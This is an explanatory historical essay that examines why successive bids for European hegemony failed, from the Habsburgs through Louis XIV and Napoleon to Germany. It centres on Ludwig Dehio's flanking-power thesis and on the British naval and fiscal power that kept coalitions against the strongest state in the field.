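# Why every bid for hegemony over Europe failed, from the Habsburgs to Hitler

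## Which powers tried to dominate Europe, and what does failure mean?

Between 1519 and 1945, the strongest power on the European continent tried several times to dominate the rest, or acted in ways that would have had that result. These powers were the Habsburgs under Emperor Charles V and his son Philip II of Spain, France under Louis XIV, France again under the Republic and Napoleon, and Germany, twice. None of them kept a commanding position, and historians still disagree about why. The German historian Ludwig Dehio argued that powers on Europe's edges, above all Britain, Russia and the United States, kept bringing in strength from outside the continent. Other explanations include the threatened states' readiness to combine, the bidders' own weaknesses, geography and luck. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing which powers belong on the list, what they were bidding for,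 and what counts as failure, and the literature is less settled on these questions than the usual list of names suggests.

### The European state system

A state system is a group of independent states in regular enough contact that each must take the others' strength into account. In *The Evolution of International Society*, Watson (1992) described how states feel less able to act alone as they become more closely involved with each other, so they make alliances, which change how each of them behaves.

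Italy had a small system of this kind in the late fifteenth century, with Milan, Venice, Florence, Naples and the papacy watching one another. In 1494 Charles VIII of France marched an army down the peninsula to claim Naples. Within a year Venice, Milan and the pope had joined with Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor to drive him out. From then on a quarrel over an Italian duchy could draw in most of western Europe. The online history encyclopedia EHNE traces the working idea of a balance of power from the Italian states to the wider struggle between the French Valois kings and the Habsburgs. It presents the idea as an alternative to the belief, inherited from Rome, that several states could have stability only if one of them dominated the others.

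The European state system had no clear outer boundary. Francis I, the Catholic king of France, enlisted the Ottoman sultan against Charles V. By the eighteenth century, Russia was one of five recognised great powers, alongside Austria, Britain, France and Prussia.

### Hegemony, empire and being the strongest

Watson placed relations between states on a spectrum running from independence through hegemony and dominion to empire. A hegemon can "lay down the law" about other states' external relations but leaves them to run their own domestic affairs. A power exercising dominion also shapes their internal government to some extent, though they remain separate states. An imperial power administers them directly. Watson noted that one power may have different kinds of relations with different neighbours.

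Napoleon's Europe in 1811 shows most of the range. France exercised empire over Amsterdam, Hamburg and Rome, which French prefects governed as parts of France. It exercised dominion over Westphalia, where Napoleon's brother Jérôme reigned as a nominally separate king under close instruction. It exercised hegemony over Prussia, which kept its own king and laws but had to close its ports to British trade after its defeat in 1806–07 and send troops against Russia in 1812.

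Hegemony means dominance by one state so great that the others can no longer act independently on matters of war and peace. A state can be the strongest without being a hegemon. France had the largest army in western Europe for most of Louis XIV's reign, but the Dutch, the English and the Austrians still went to war with it when they judged they had to. A bid for hegemony is a sustained effort by the strongest continental state that would have led to hegemony if it had succeeded, whether or not its rulers described it that way.

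Other writers use "hegemony" differently. Watson allowed a group of states to be hegemonic together, and held that the five great powers exercised a diffused hegemony after 1815. By that definition, hegemony in Europe did not always fail. More confusingly, as Goldstein noted in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, some scholars apply the term to the power that tried for military supremacy and lost, such as Napoleonic France, while more apply it to the leading country that emerged afterwards, such as Britain after 1815. Britain then had the world's strongest navy and most advanced industry, but it could not dictate when Austria or Russia went to war.

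### Balancing, bandwagoning and buck-passing

Balancing means resisting the strongest state, either by allying against it or by building up one's own forces. In 1525 Charles V's army captured Francis I at the battle of Pavia, and the peace terms of the following year required France to give up Burgundy and its claims in Italy. According to *En recuerdo de Carlos V* (Sánchez y García Saúco, 2000), the victory upset the equilibrium in Italy, Pope Clement VII moved closer to France, Henry VIII of England abruptly did the same, and the League of Cognac reopened the war in 1526. Clement, who had no quarrel with Charles over religion, feared a neighbour who now held both ends of the peninsula.

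Bandwagoning means joining the strongest state, out of fear or to share in the gains. Mussolini brought Italy into the war on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was already collapsing and he expected a place at the peace conference.

Buck-passing means leaving resistance to others. Britain after 1919 is a common example. It pulled back from the continent, which left France to do most of the work of containing Germany. Prospect's *The 500 year war* (2013), a review of Brendan Simms's history of Europe, says Britain ignored Germany's revival until it was too late to stop Hitler. Some of this was inattention, which is hard to distinguish from deliberate buck-passing from the outside.

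Bandwagoning, or choosing to join the stronger side, raises a similar problem. Prussia and Austria both supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia, but only after they had fought him and lost. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, argued that if states sided with France only after threats and military defeats, their conduct is poor evidence of bandwagoning. This seems right, and it means that a list of alliances at a single date can give a wrong picture of what governments wanted.

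### The six bids

| Bid | Dates | Greatest extent | Main opponents | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles V | 1519–56 | 1547: Spain and its American lands, Naples, Sicily, Sardinia, Milan, the Low Countries and the imperial title, with his brother Ferdinand in Austria | France, the Ottoman Empire, German Protestant princes | Peace of Augsburg (1555) in Germany; abdication and division of the lands (1555–56); Cateau-Cambrésis (1559) with France |
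| Philip II | 1556–98 | 1580s: Spain, Portugal and both overseas empires, Milan, Naples, Sicily and much of the Low Countries | Dutch rebels, England, France, the Ottoman Empire | Vervins (1598) with France; London (1604) with England; twelve-year truce with the Dutch (1609) |
| Louis XIV | 1667–1714 | 1701–04: France enlarged to the Rhine at Strasbourg, a grandson on the Spanish throne, French troops in the Spanish Netherlands and Milan | Dutch Republic, England (Britain from 1707), Austria | Utrecht (1713), Rastatt and Baden (1714) |
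| Revolutionary and Napoleonic France | 1792–1815 | 1812: France from Rome to the Baltic, dependent states in Italy, Germany and Poland, Austria and Prussia as unwilling allies | Britain, Austria, Russia, Prussia | Treaties of Paris (1814, 1815) and Congress of Vienna (1815) |
| Germany | 1914–18 | Mid-1918: Belgium, north-eastern France, Poland, the Baltic provinces and Ukraine | France, Russia, Britain, Italy, the United States from 1917 | Armistice (1918), Versailles (1919) |
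| Germany | 1939–45 | Autumn 1942: from the French Atlantic coast to the Volga and from northern Norway into Egypt, allies included | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States, France until 1940 | Unconditional surrender and four-power occupation (1945) |

The Prospect review lists the same six names in pairs: Charles V and Philip II, Louis XIV and Napoleon, Kaiser Wilhelm II and Hitler. The political scientist George Modelski, whose work Goldstein summarised, observed that after most of the great wars the winning coalition broke up and one of its members became the next challenger. France helped wear down the Habsburgs before other powers came to fear it, and Prussia was among the victors of 1815.

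### The disputed entries

Charles V is the earliest disputed case on the list. Much of what he ruled came to him through his grandparents' marriages, a process that Pagden's *Not Quite Master of All He Surveyed* calls "matrimonial imperialism", a phrase borrowed from Charles's biographer Geoffrey Parker. He inherited Austria and the Burgundian lands, including the Low Countries, from his father's side, and Spain, southern Italy and the Americas from his mother's. In 1519 the German electors chose him as emperor over Francis I. Sánchez y García Saúco favoured the reading that he spent the rest of his reign holding this inheritance together and trying to unite Christian princes against the Ottomans. Speaking before Pope Paul III in 1536, Charles complained that some people said he wished to be monarch of the world, and insisted that his thoughts and deeds showed the opposite. He also took less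 than his victories might have allowed. In 1529 he gave up possession of Burgundy, though not his claim to it, in return for peace with France.

The views of Charles's chancellor in the 1520s, Mercurino di Gattinara, count against the defensive reading. Gattinara took the ideal of a universal monarchy from Dante and regarded Italy as the key to it. Mutschlechner, in *Charles V and the dream of a universal monarchy*, argued that Charles himself adopted a similar ideal as his power grew, and that the imperial title was meant to be the basis for a claim to hegemony in Europe. Charles's attempt to strengthen the emperor's authority over the German princes fits Mutschlechner's reading better than the defensive one.

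The speech of 1536 is weak evidence either way, since a ruler facing the charge would deny it whether or not it was true. Charles's conduct over Milan is better evidence. He kept the duchy when its last Sforza duke died without heirs in 1535, and made his son Philip duke in 1540. Holding Milan gave the Habsburgs the land route between Italy and Germany and extended their encirclement of France. Charles may well have thought of this as defence, but a France without allies, hemmed in at the Pyrenees, the Rhine and Flanders, would have had little independence left, so he belongs on the list.

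Louis XIV is a more doubtful case. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, counted three wars in modern history that decided who would lead the whole system. He did not include any of Louis's wars, and he treated the century and a half after 1648 as a time of mostly limited wars. Modelski, however, counted the fighting of 1688–1713 as a global war. Whiteneck went further, arguing that the France of "natural frontiers" the revolutionaries wanted in 1792 differed little from what Louis had wanted in 1688.

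The case for counting Louis XIV among the rulers who sought to dominate Europe depends largely on the Spanish succession. In 1700 the childless Charles II of Spain left his whole monarchy to Louis's grandson Philip, or to an Austrian archduke if the French refused. Louis could reasonably see acceptance as the safer course. But he then preserved Philip's claim to the French throne and moved French troops into fortresses in the Spanish Netherlands where the Dutch had kept garrisons. For most of his reign, the pursuit of territory and prestige explains his policy well enough. After 1700, however, a French victory could have joined France and Spain under one family, and his enemies had good reason to treat that as a bid for hegemony, whatever he intended. The Anglo-Spanish treaty signed at Utrecht in 1713 named "an equal balance of power" as the means to peace.

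Historians disagree about whether Germany was already seeking to dominate Europe before the First World War. In September 1914, about a month into the war, the office of Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg drew up a programme of aims: France permanently weakened, Belgium reduced to a dependent state, Russia pushed back from the German border, and a central European economic union under German leadership. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that these aims continued pre-war ambitions. His critics replied that aims drawn up in the expectation of a quick victory are weak evidence of why Germany went to war. EHNE assigns responsibility more widely, arguing that each of the major states was ready to risk a great war in 1914, believing that the balance was in its favour and fearing that this would not last.

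Germany's prewar intentions matter less for this list, though, than for the question of guilt. The French sociologist Raymond Aron, whom Gilpin quoted, called the conflict a war of hegemony because hegemony was "if not the conscious motive, at any rate the inevitable consequence" of victory by one side. The treaty that Germany imposed on Russia at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918, which took away Poland, the Baltic provinces and Ukraine, gives some idea of what a German victory would have meant. Germany's entry therefore starts in 1914, whether or not Fischer was right.

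The most awkward omission is the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, in which the Austrian and Spanish Habsburgs fought the Dutch, various German princes, Denmark, Sweden and finally France. Gilpin made it the first of his three hegemonic wars and described it as the defeat of a Habsburg "bid for universal empire". Nye, in *Old Wars Future Wars*, wrote that historians disagree about exactly which wars were hegemonic but that most would include this one. The case for leaving it out is that the two Habsburg branches had different aims. The emperor Ferdinand II was mainly concerned with his authority and the Catholic religion inside Germany, and Spain with recovering the Dutch provinces. Even so, a joint victory might have left France unable to resist them.

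Counting this seventh case affects the argument about causes. France, Sweden and the Dutch did most to stop the Habsburgs, while England and Russia played little part. Including the war therefore adds a bid that continental states defeated largely by themselves, which fits the theory of reliable balancing better than it fits Dehio's argument.

### Three meanings of failure

Some bids for hegemony never achieved dominance. Charles V beat the German Protestant princes at Mühlberg in 1547, but five years later he had to flee a new revolt backed by France. Philip II took Portugal in 1580, but he could not subdue the Dutch, and his Armada failed against England in 1588. In 1914–18, Germany beat Russia but not France or Britain. In each case at least one major continental opponent kept fighting, so an explanation has to account for resistance by states that were still intact.

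Napoleon and Hitler failed differently, by gaining dominance over most of the continent and then losing it. Between making peace with Russia at Tilsit in 1807 and invading it in 1812, Napoleon defeated Austria again and faced no great power on the mainland that could challenge him alone, although Britain remained at war with him and Spain rose against him in 1808. Hitler held a comparable position from the fall of France in June 1940 until late 1942, with Britain undefeated throughout and the Soviet Union fighting him from June 1941. The question in these two cases is how anyone dislodged a power that had already beaten most of its neighbours. Strength from outside the conquered area is an obvious possible explanation, which is one reason the cases support Dehio's argument so strongly.

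A third sense of "failure" concerns what the loser had left. All six bids failed, but the outcomes ranged from an expensive disappointment to the end of a state. Louis XIV never achieved hegemony, but he ended his wars with Strasbourg and Franche-Comté still French and his grandson still king of Spain, on condition that the two crowns never unite. France remained a great power, as it did after 1815, when it lost Napoleon's conquests but soon became one of the five powers that managed Europe together. Germany in 1918 lost territory, its colonies and most of its army, yet kept enough people and industry to try again within a generation. In 1945 it lost its government altogether, and the victors divided the country.

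### A list drawn up afterwards

The people who compiled this roster knew the outcomes, and they picked the powers that had frightened much of Europe and then lost, passing over others whose ambitions came to less. Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, argued that most of the great powers between 1713 and 1792 also wanted primacy and lacked only the money and armies for it, and he called their diplomats "frustrated Napoleons". Austria and Spain considered annexing parts of France in 1725, and in 1756 the Austrian minister Kaunitz wanted to destroy Prussia, not just recover the province of Silesia. Sofka's evidence shows great ruthlessness, but planning to break up one rival is less ambitious than planning to command them all. Still, if he is even partly right, the six stood out because they had the means to get further, not because of what they intended.

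Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 are also missing. They changed the distribution of power in Europe more than any of Louis XIV's campaigns did, and an observer in 1871 might well have seen them as the start of a bid for hegemony. Bismarck then stopped, and historians treat those wars as part of German unification.

The number of bids is not fixed either. Modelski treated 1914–45 as a single conflict, which turns two cases into one. Goldstein, who set Modelski's winners beside Dehio's losers, added the Soviet Union in brackets as a possible further aspirant. *The Past and Future of War* includes, "arguably", the United States since the end of the Cold War. Depending on the criteria, there are perhaps four to eight cases, which is a small number from which to establish any law. Several are also linked, since Philip inherited his father's quarrels and Hitler set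 out to reverse the result of 1918. A successful bid would have replaced the European state system with something closer to an empire, so a list of bids made within a system that survived was always likely to be a list of failures.

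## What did Ludwig Dehio argue?

Ludwig Dehio (1888–1963) spent most of his career in archives. He came from Königsberg in East Prussia, took his doctorate at Strasbourg in 1912 and worked between the wars in the Prussian state archives in Berlin. After 1945 he ran the state archive at Marburg. *ARCHIVnachrichten* (2008), a newsletter of the Hessian archives, describes him as one of three "patriarchs" who led them in the post-war years. From 1949 to 1956 he also edited the *Historische Zeitschrift*, Germany's leading historical journal. He published his main book, *Gleichgewicht oder Hegemonie* ("Balance or Hegemony"), in 1948, and it appeared in English in 1962 as *The Precarious Balance*.

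Dehio later applied the argument to Germany in a series of essays. One was a lecture to the congress of German historians in September 1951, which Majocchi (1988) reprinted with an introduction in *Ludwig Dehio*. The essays can mislead a reader who starts with them because, as Thompson (1992) pointed out in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, they focus on Germany and the sea powers at the expense of Europe's eastern flank, which the book covers more fully.

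### Ranke's balance and the German fleet

Dehio was arguing against a view common in his own profession. Many German historians of his youth followed Leopold von Ranke (1795–1886), whose essay *The Great Powers* (1833) treated European history as a rivalry among states. According to Moses, in *Comprehending Great Power Relations Today*, Ranke thought of nations as "ideas of God", each striving to establish itself against the others. He did not expect any of them to win outright. The German periodical APuZ (1954) describes the balance of power as central to Ranke's view of European history. In that view, the balance repeatedly stopped one great power from gaining hegemony and so preserved the variety on which European culture depended.

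Around 1900 the historians Max Lenz and Erich Marcks applied Ranke's essay to the empires of their own time. They reasoned that the world should have a balance of power, as Europe did, and that Britain's command of the sea gave it the position Napoleon had once held on land. On this view, Germany's new battle fleet would benefit everyone. Otto Hintze wanted a balance at sea to match the one on land, and he expected Japan and the Islamic world to turn against British supremacy as well. Majocchi found similar views in Hans Delbrück, Hermann Oncken and Friedrich Meinecke, all among Germany's best-known historians.

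Dehio thought that they had misread both Britain and Ranke. In Thompson's summary, their basic error was to assume that Germany could improve its standing as a world power without British governments seeing it as an acute threat. World politics did not work like continental politics on a larger scale. Majocchi pointed out that Germany needed the resources of the whole continent to challenge Britain at sea, so a war meant to free the world from British supremacy began with the invasion of Belgium and France.

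Dehio kept many of Ranke's ideas. Zack (2020), in *Response of Aaron M. Zack to the review of his book*, quotes him as adopting Ranke's view that the West had formed a political and cultural unity since the migrations at the end of the Roman Empire. Dehio also kept the principle that a state's external position shapes its internal constitution more than the reverse. Prussia, with great powers on several sides, organised itself around its army, while Britain could rely on its navy for security and have more liberal institutions.

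### How the mechanism works

Dehio wrote that the states of Europe agreed on only one thing, preventing any one of them from uniting the continent. This explains why they formed coalitions, but not why those coalitions kept winning for four centuries, which is what Dehio wanted to explain.

1. One continental state outgrows its neighbours and expands.
2. The expansion brings it into conflict with the leading sea power, which cannot tolerate a single master on the opposite coast.
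3. Other threatened states join a coalition, usually under the sea power's leadership, until the would-be hegemon is fighting almost alone.
4. Flanking powers, meaning states on the edge of Europe that draw on territory and resources beyond it, bring those resources into the war. Western sea powers draw on overseas trade and colonies, and eastern land powers on the Eurasian interior. Dehio called these additions "new weights" thrown into the scales.
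5. The coalition wears the strongest state down and the balance returns, until another state grows strong enough to upset it.

In the 1951 lecture Dehio called the clash between the strongest continental state and the reigning sea power the central factor in each of these struggles. In 1914, he argued, German expansion made a world war possible, but Britain's reaction turned it into a struggle for hegemony over Europe. Each side believed it was resisting the other's hegemony. The Germans were aiming for a place among the world powers and regarded the European balance as nearly obsolete. The British were defending that balance, and gradually pushed Germany into the isolated position of a state bidding for the continent.

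Dehio's account and the theory of reliable balancing predict the same events until the coalition forms. They disagree about the importance of the outside reserve, the strength that lies beyond the contested core of a system and can enter it against a would-be hegemon. If balancing is reliable, the threatened states could have won with Europe's own resources, but Dehio thought they would have lost without the outside reserve.

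### The rivalry of the flanking powers and the price of rescue

Dehio added a second factor to the struggle between hegemony and balance, the rivalry between the flanking powers. It began in the early eighteenth century, as Russia grew, and was pursued mostly between the great wars. Britain and Russia both wanted to keep any of the old continental states from dominating Europe, partly so that they could go on expanding elsewhere. But Russia was also expanding inside Europe, taking one piece after another of its eastern edge. When a new bid for hegemony became dangerous enough, the two flanks put their rivalry aside, then resumed it afterwards.

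Each time the flanking powers rescued the independence of the continental states, they came out of the war with larger empires, so the next would-be hegemon met stronger opponents. Zack (2017), in *Hegemonic war and grand strategy*, reconstructed this part of the argument in detail, and López Rodríguez (2019) summarises it in a review, *Aaron M. Zack, Hegemonic War and Grand Strategy*. The defeat of Louis XIV restored a plurality of powers on land but not at sea, where Britain reduced the Dutch to a junior partner. France later hit back, trying to weaken Britain by helping its American colonies win their independence, which Dehio believed they could not have done alone. This helped to produce a larger flanking power, as the United States built up its own sphere in the western hemisphere and, in the twentieth century, replaced Britain as the leading sea power.

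One can tell the same story as the preservation of European freedom or of European division. In its review of the English edition, Kirkus Reviews took the second view, describing British sea policy as the backbone of Europe's disunity and noting Dehio's hope that the continental countries would now consolidate.

By 1945, resisting hegemony had weakened Europe too much for the system to survive. Dehio compared Europe to one side of a pair of scales that had become so light it shot upwards. For four centuries events in Europe had shaped those overseas, but now the rivalry between the Soviet Union and the English-speaking powers determined what happened in Europe. He thought the series of European bids for hegemony had ended for good, but he warned against simply extending its pattern to a global system, where no outside powers remained to intervene.

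### Why would-be hegemons misjudged the sea

Dehio argued that French and German leaders missed this regular pattern because each strongest power was new to its position. It had risen by fighting neighbours on land, and that experience was little use against an island whose resources grew as the war went on. Britain could draw on the memory of earlier coalitions, but Wilhelm II's Germany inherited no useful tradition from Napoleon's France. The continental challenger usually prepared its armies well and improvised its politics. As complete victory became less likely, its rulers risked more to win it. Dehio called this combination of power and blindness "daemonic".

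Dehio's best evidence comes from Germany between 1914 and 1939. During the First World War the more cautious Germans looked to the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, in which Frederick the Great had outlasted a larger coalition. Dehio objected that Frederick had not been fighting for hegemony, and that a strategy of attrition on land was of little use once Britain was wearing Germany down at sea. After the defeat, Germans blamed treason at home, enemy deceit and avoidable mistakes. Few of them saw that the United States had a solid interest in preventing one power from uniting Europe, and many Americans soon dismissed their own intervention as the product of propaganda. German nationalists concluded that better leaders could have won. Spain in the seventeenth century and France after 1815 had been too exhausted to test such beliefs, but Germany still had the strength to try again.

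Hitler's bid differed from the Kaiser's in its sequence. German nationalists after 1918 wanted to secure a continental base first, as the Kaiser's critics said he should have done before challenging Britain. Hitler still faced another coalition of sea powers and Russia. Dehio concluded that traits which looked peculiarly German in the 1940s had appeared, in milder forms, in earlier powers that had reached the same position.

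This part of the theory is weaker than the rest. "Daemonic" describes escalation more than it explains it, and it is hard to say what evidence would show that a government was not daemonic. The charge of blindness also fits Napoleon poorly. He closed the continent's ports to British goods because he understood that Britain's strength lay in its trade, but he lacked a navy that could attack that trade. Dehio's case is more convincing for Germany, where he could name and quote the historians who had misjudged Britain.

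### The missing flanking power against Charles V

Charles V is the hardest of the six cases for Dehio. Russia played almost no part in western European politics in the early sixteenth century, and England was a second-rank power that changed sides during Charles's reign. Portugal had the ocean trade and an Atlantic coast, and might have been the western counterweight, but Dehio argued that it lay too close to Spain to act very independently. Thompson thought Dehio exaggerated this for the years before 1580, since Portugal kept its overseas possessions separate from Spain's, but agreed that Portugal never became the counterweight.

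The Ottoman Empire is a much better candidate. It lay on Europe's south-eastern edge and drew soldiers and taxes from Anatolia, Syria and Egypt. Sultan Suleiman destroyed the Hungarian army in 1526, and for most of the next eighty years Habsburg and Ottoman forces fought along the Hungarian frontier. The timing of Charles's wars in Germany suggests that this mattered. He needed quiet in Hungary before he could deal with the German Protestants, and he beat them at Mühlberg in 1547 while a truce with the sultan held. When the princes rose against him again in 1552, the war in Hungary had resumed. France and the princes did most of the damage that year, so the Ottomans were at best one cause among several, but Charles did have an enemy with large resources outside Europe. López Rodríguez's account of Zack's reading also mentions Turkey alongside England as a restraining power on the continent's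 edge.

Counting the Ottomans preserves Dehio's idea of an outside reserve, but the rest of his mechanism still has some problems. No island power led a coalition against Charles V, and his own state gained the most from the world overseas during his reign. For most of the sixteenth century, the new resources from across the Atlantic strengthened the would-be hegemon. American silver helped pay for Habsburg armies, and after 1580 Philip II had the Portuguese empire too.

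### Can anyone identify a flank before the result?

The Ottoman case points to a wider difficulty. If historians call a state a flanking power because it helped to defeat the strongest state, then the claim that flanking powers defeat the strongest state is true by definition. Historians can avoid this only by classifying states using facts that an observer could have known at the start of the war. Two such facts seem to capture Dehio's idea: whether the strongest continental army could overrun the state's home territory, and whether the state drew large resources from outside Europe.

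| State and period | Could the strongest land power overrun it? | Large resources from outside Europe? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1520s–1550s | Possibly; Habsburg armies invaded but never conquered it | No | Fought Charles V |
| Ottoman Empire, 1520s–1550s | No | Yes | Fought Charles V, with truces |
| Portugal, 1580 | Yes, and Philip II did | Yes | Passed to Philip II |
| England, 1588 | Only with control of the Channel | Few as yet | Fought Philip II |
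| Dutch Republic, 1672 | Very nearly; French and allied troops took three of its seven provinces | Yes, through trade | Fought Louis XIV |
| Britain, 1793–1815 | Only with control of the Channel | Yes | Fought France almost throughout |
| Russia, 1807–15 | Napoleon tried and failed | Yes, east of the Urals | Napoleon's partner until relations broke down, then his enemy |
| Soviet Union, 1939–45 | Hitler tried and failed | Yes | Hitler's partner until he attacked, then his enemy |
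| United States, 1914–18 | No | Yes | Neutral until 1917 |

Britain after 1700 and the United States clearly fit Dehio's argument that powers on the edge of the European system defeated these bids with resources from outside Europe. France does not fit, because it was inside the system and resisted the Habsburgs with its own resources. The Dutch fit only partly, since their money came from overseas trade but their territory lay within a few days' march of a French army. England did not yet have an empire in 1588, so its resistance to Philip II owed more to the Channel than to overseas wealth.

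Russia presents a different problem. It meets both conditions, yet Tsar Alexander I made an alliance with Napoleon in 1807 and Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939. Geography gave Russia the means to stop a hegemon but did not determine whether it would use them. Dehio answered that flanking powers had a basic interest in preventing continental hegemony. Russia did end up fighting in both cases, but after Napoleon and Hitler invaded. If either had left Russia alone, it might not have joined the coalition in time.

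Dehio did not always draw the line between Europe and the outside world in the same place. In the 1951 lecture he described American entry into the First World War as the first time Europe had been unable to master a threat of hegemony by its own efforts. That makes sense only if Britain and Russia, the rescuers of 1812–15, belong to Europe. The classification that López Rodríguez attributes to Zack helps a little, because it separates a strong European sea power from a power located entirely outside Europe. On that reading, Britain's membership of the European system is no objection to his argument, because what matters is where Britain's resources came from.

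### Does the thesis excuse Germany?

Dehio's theory could easily comfort Germans in 1948, because it placed Germany in a line after Spain and France. Majocchi, an admirer, wrote that Dehio refused to accept German guilt and blamed an outdated European system for driving Germany to its folly. Dehio's lecture to German historians was harder on Germany. He told them that their country alone had threatened the vital centres of British power, and that nothing creative could follow without "unconditional recognition" of the terrible role it had played.

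Dehio's mechanism excuses Germany less than it seems to. Later writers have described the pressures on a state in Germany's position much as he did. Hildebrand (1993) repeated the judgement that Germany was an "awkward size", too strong to leave the continental balance undisturbed. Mitchell (2023) argued that a great power in the centre is always tempted to arm against its rivals, and that arming is likely to bring about the hostile coalition it fears. But Dehio found no trace of a German conflict with the leading sea power before Germany began building a battle fleet around the turn of the century. Germany had been in the middle of Europe all along, and its government could have decided not to build the fleet.

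Dehio judged Germany's intentions in 1914 more leniently. When Fritz Fischer's book on Germany's war aims appeared, Dehio called it a representative work of an "angry generation" marked by the Hitler years. According to Herzfeld (1963), he thought the book's basic fault was that it kept emphasizing the offensive side of everything Germany did. This view fits a theory in which a state can bid for hegemony without planning to, but it also spared Dehio some uncomfortable questions about the July crisis.

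The comparison with earlier powers cannot explain the murder of Europe's Jews, which has no parallel in the careers of Louis XIV or Napoleon. Dehio did recognise that the Third Reich broke with its predecessors. In the passages that Zack quotes, he says it rejected every value of human personality that the West had honoured and lacked the kind of world mission that had won the French Revolution and Bolshevism followers abroad.

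### What evidence would count against it?

The strong version of Dehio's thesis is that no coalition could have beaten the strongest state without help from outside. A single clear exception would refute this, and the Thirty Years' War may be one. A weaker version holds that outside help was the most important reason the coalitions succeeded. It allows for exceptions, so it is harder to disprove. Thompson tested some of Dehio's generalisations statistically and found that peaks of land power and sea power alternated between 1494 and 1945. This finding bears on the pattern of rise and response more than on what the outside help achieved.

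Other state systems offer a further check. According to López Rodríguez, Zack found that the Greek cities frustrated Athens's attempts at hegemony without needing an outside power. This example is shaky, because Persia paid for much of the Spartan fleet that finally defeated Athens in 405 BC. Renaissance Italy is a better example, since none of its main states ever conquered all the others, so there was no conquest for an outsider to reverse.

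The Italian case suggests a narrower, more defensible claim. Outside help may be unnecessary while several major continental states are still fighting, but decisive once the strongest power has beaten them, as Napoleon and Hitler did. A conquered Europe that freed itself would be evidence against this claim. Spain came closest in the summer of 1808, when a Spanish army forced some 18,000 French troops to surrender after the battle of Bailén, before any British army had fought in the peninsula. Napoleon then crossed the Pyrenees with a much larger force and was in Madrid by December.

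## How did Britain's navy and money keep coalitions in the field?

Napoleon's capture of Madrid in December 1808 did not end the war in Spain, partly because Britain could still land troops, muskets and silver on the coasts of Spain and Portugal. Britain could do this because its navy kept out invaders and protected its trade. Taxes on that trade and on the British population gave the government a steady revenue, which let it borrow very large sums cheaply. It used some of the money for subsidies, which were grants of money or arms to help continental allies keep their armies in the field.

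### Ships, trade and taxes

A 74-gun warship cost £50,000 to build in 1780, ten times as much as the largest factory in England, according to an estimate repeated by Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues (2025) in *Dissecting the Sinews of Power*. They date England's naval lead over the Dutch to the second half of the seventeenth century, and over the French to the early eighteenth. In wartime, British squadrons watched the main French naval bases, so French fleets could rarely combine to cover an invasion. Other warships escorted merchant convoys.

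Until about 1975, according to the New York Review of Books, historians who compared the English state of the eighteenth century with the French one tended to conclude that it was small, weak and decentralised. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) attacked that view, and the tax figures bear him out. O’Brien (2011), in *The Contributions of Warfare with Revolutionary and Napoleonic France*, calculated the burden in successive wars:

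| War years | Taxes as a share of national income | Taxation per head in constant prices (1693–97 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1693–97 | 6.7% | 100 |
| 1703–12 | 9.1% | 158 |
| 1743–47 | 8.7% | 189 |
| 1758–62 | 11.5% | 236 |
| 1778–82 | 11.7% | 277 |
| 1812–15 | 18.2% | 679 |

O'Brien found that growth during the Industrial Revolution explains little of the last jump in taxation. Less than 10 per cent of the extra taxation for the wars of 1793–1815 came from increases in the volume of goods and incomes that the state already taxed. Higher rates supplied 55 per cent and new taxes 36 per cent. The most important new tax was the income tax, which began in 1799 and raised about £156 million by the end of the wars, more than twice what Britain gave to all its allies.

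The share of this revenue that came from outside Europe matters a good deal for Dehio's argument. Brewer treated customs duties as the tax on foreign trade and the excise as a tax on goods made at home. On that reading, trade's share of the two combined fell over the eighteenth century, to around 30 per cent. Dal Bó and colleagues used archival records to break the excise down by commodity, and found that excise officers had always taxed imports such as tobacco and foreign spirits as well. On their figures, the share from traded goods rose from about 40 per cent early in the century to more than half around 1800.

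Some of the traded goods, such as wine, came from Europe. Tea, tobacco, coffee, spices and sugar brought in about half of the revenue from traded goods in 1818, so colonial and Asian products supplied roughly a quarter of customs and excise combined. Their share of all wartime taxation was lower because the government also collected income tax. British consumers paid these duties too, mostly out of incomes earned at home. Overseas trade gave the government goods that were easy to tax at the docks and made many taxpayers richer, but much of the money behind the coalitions came from Britain's own economy. The financial part of Dehio's outside reserve therefore came partly from heavy taxation within a European country.

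### Why Britain could borrow more cheaply than France

Even taxes at this level did not cover the cost of a major war while it was being fought. The national debt rose from under £2 million in the reign of James II (1685–88) to £854 million after the Napoleonic wars, about 2.7 times the national income (O'Brien 2006, *Mercantilist Institutions for the Pursuit of Power with Profit*). Up to 85 per cent of government borrowing between 1688 and 1815 paid for war.

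In the later wars Britain borrowed mainly by selling consols, government bonds that paid £3 a year on a face value of £100. The state could buy them back at face value but never had to. When bad news from the front pushed the market price down to £60, the government paid £3 a year for every £60 it raised, an interest rate of 5 per cent. Investors bought at such times partly because they expected the price to recover when peace came. By the end of the century, according to O'Brien, they worried very little about default. Parliament voted the taxes that paid the interest, and many bondholders belonged to the class that sat in Parliament.

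Interest rates fell as confidence grew. The British government cut the rate on its loans from the Bank of England and the South Sea Company from 6 per cent to 5 per cent in 1717, and by stages to 3 per cent in 1757. France paid more. Velde and Weir (2009), in *The Financial Market and Government Debt Policy in France, 1746–1793*, described the French monarchy as a persistent default risk because institutional obstacles made it hard to raise taxes. Their estimates for one of the safest French bonds, reproduced in *On French Interest Rates* by @HDI1780 (2014), were 6.54 per cent in 1746, during a war, and 4.79 per cent in 1751, after it, when Britain was paying 3.5 per cent on the company loans.

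France's problem was its record as a debtor more than the size of its debt. *The French Public Debt in the Nineteenth Century* (Velde, 2024) puts French public debt in 1789 at 65 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and British debt at 135 per cent, yet it was France that had the financial crisis. In 1797 the revolutionary government repaid two-thirds of its debt in worthless paper. This left France with a debt of only about 9 per cent of GDP in 1802, but its bonds still yielded 11 per cent that year. The yield fell as Napoleon put the finances in order, but it stayed well above Britain's.

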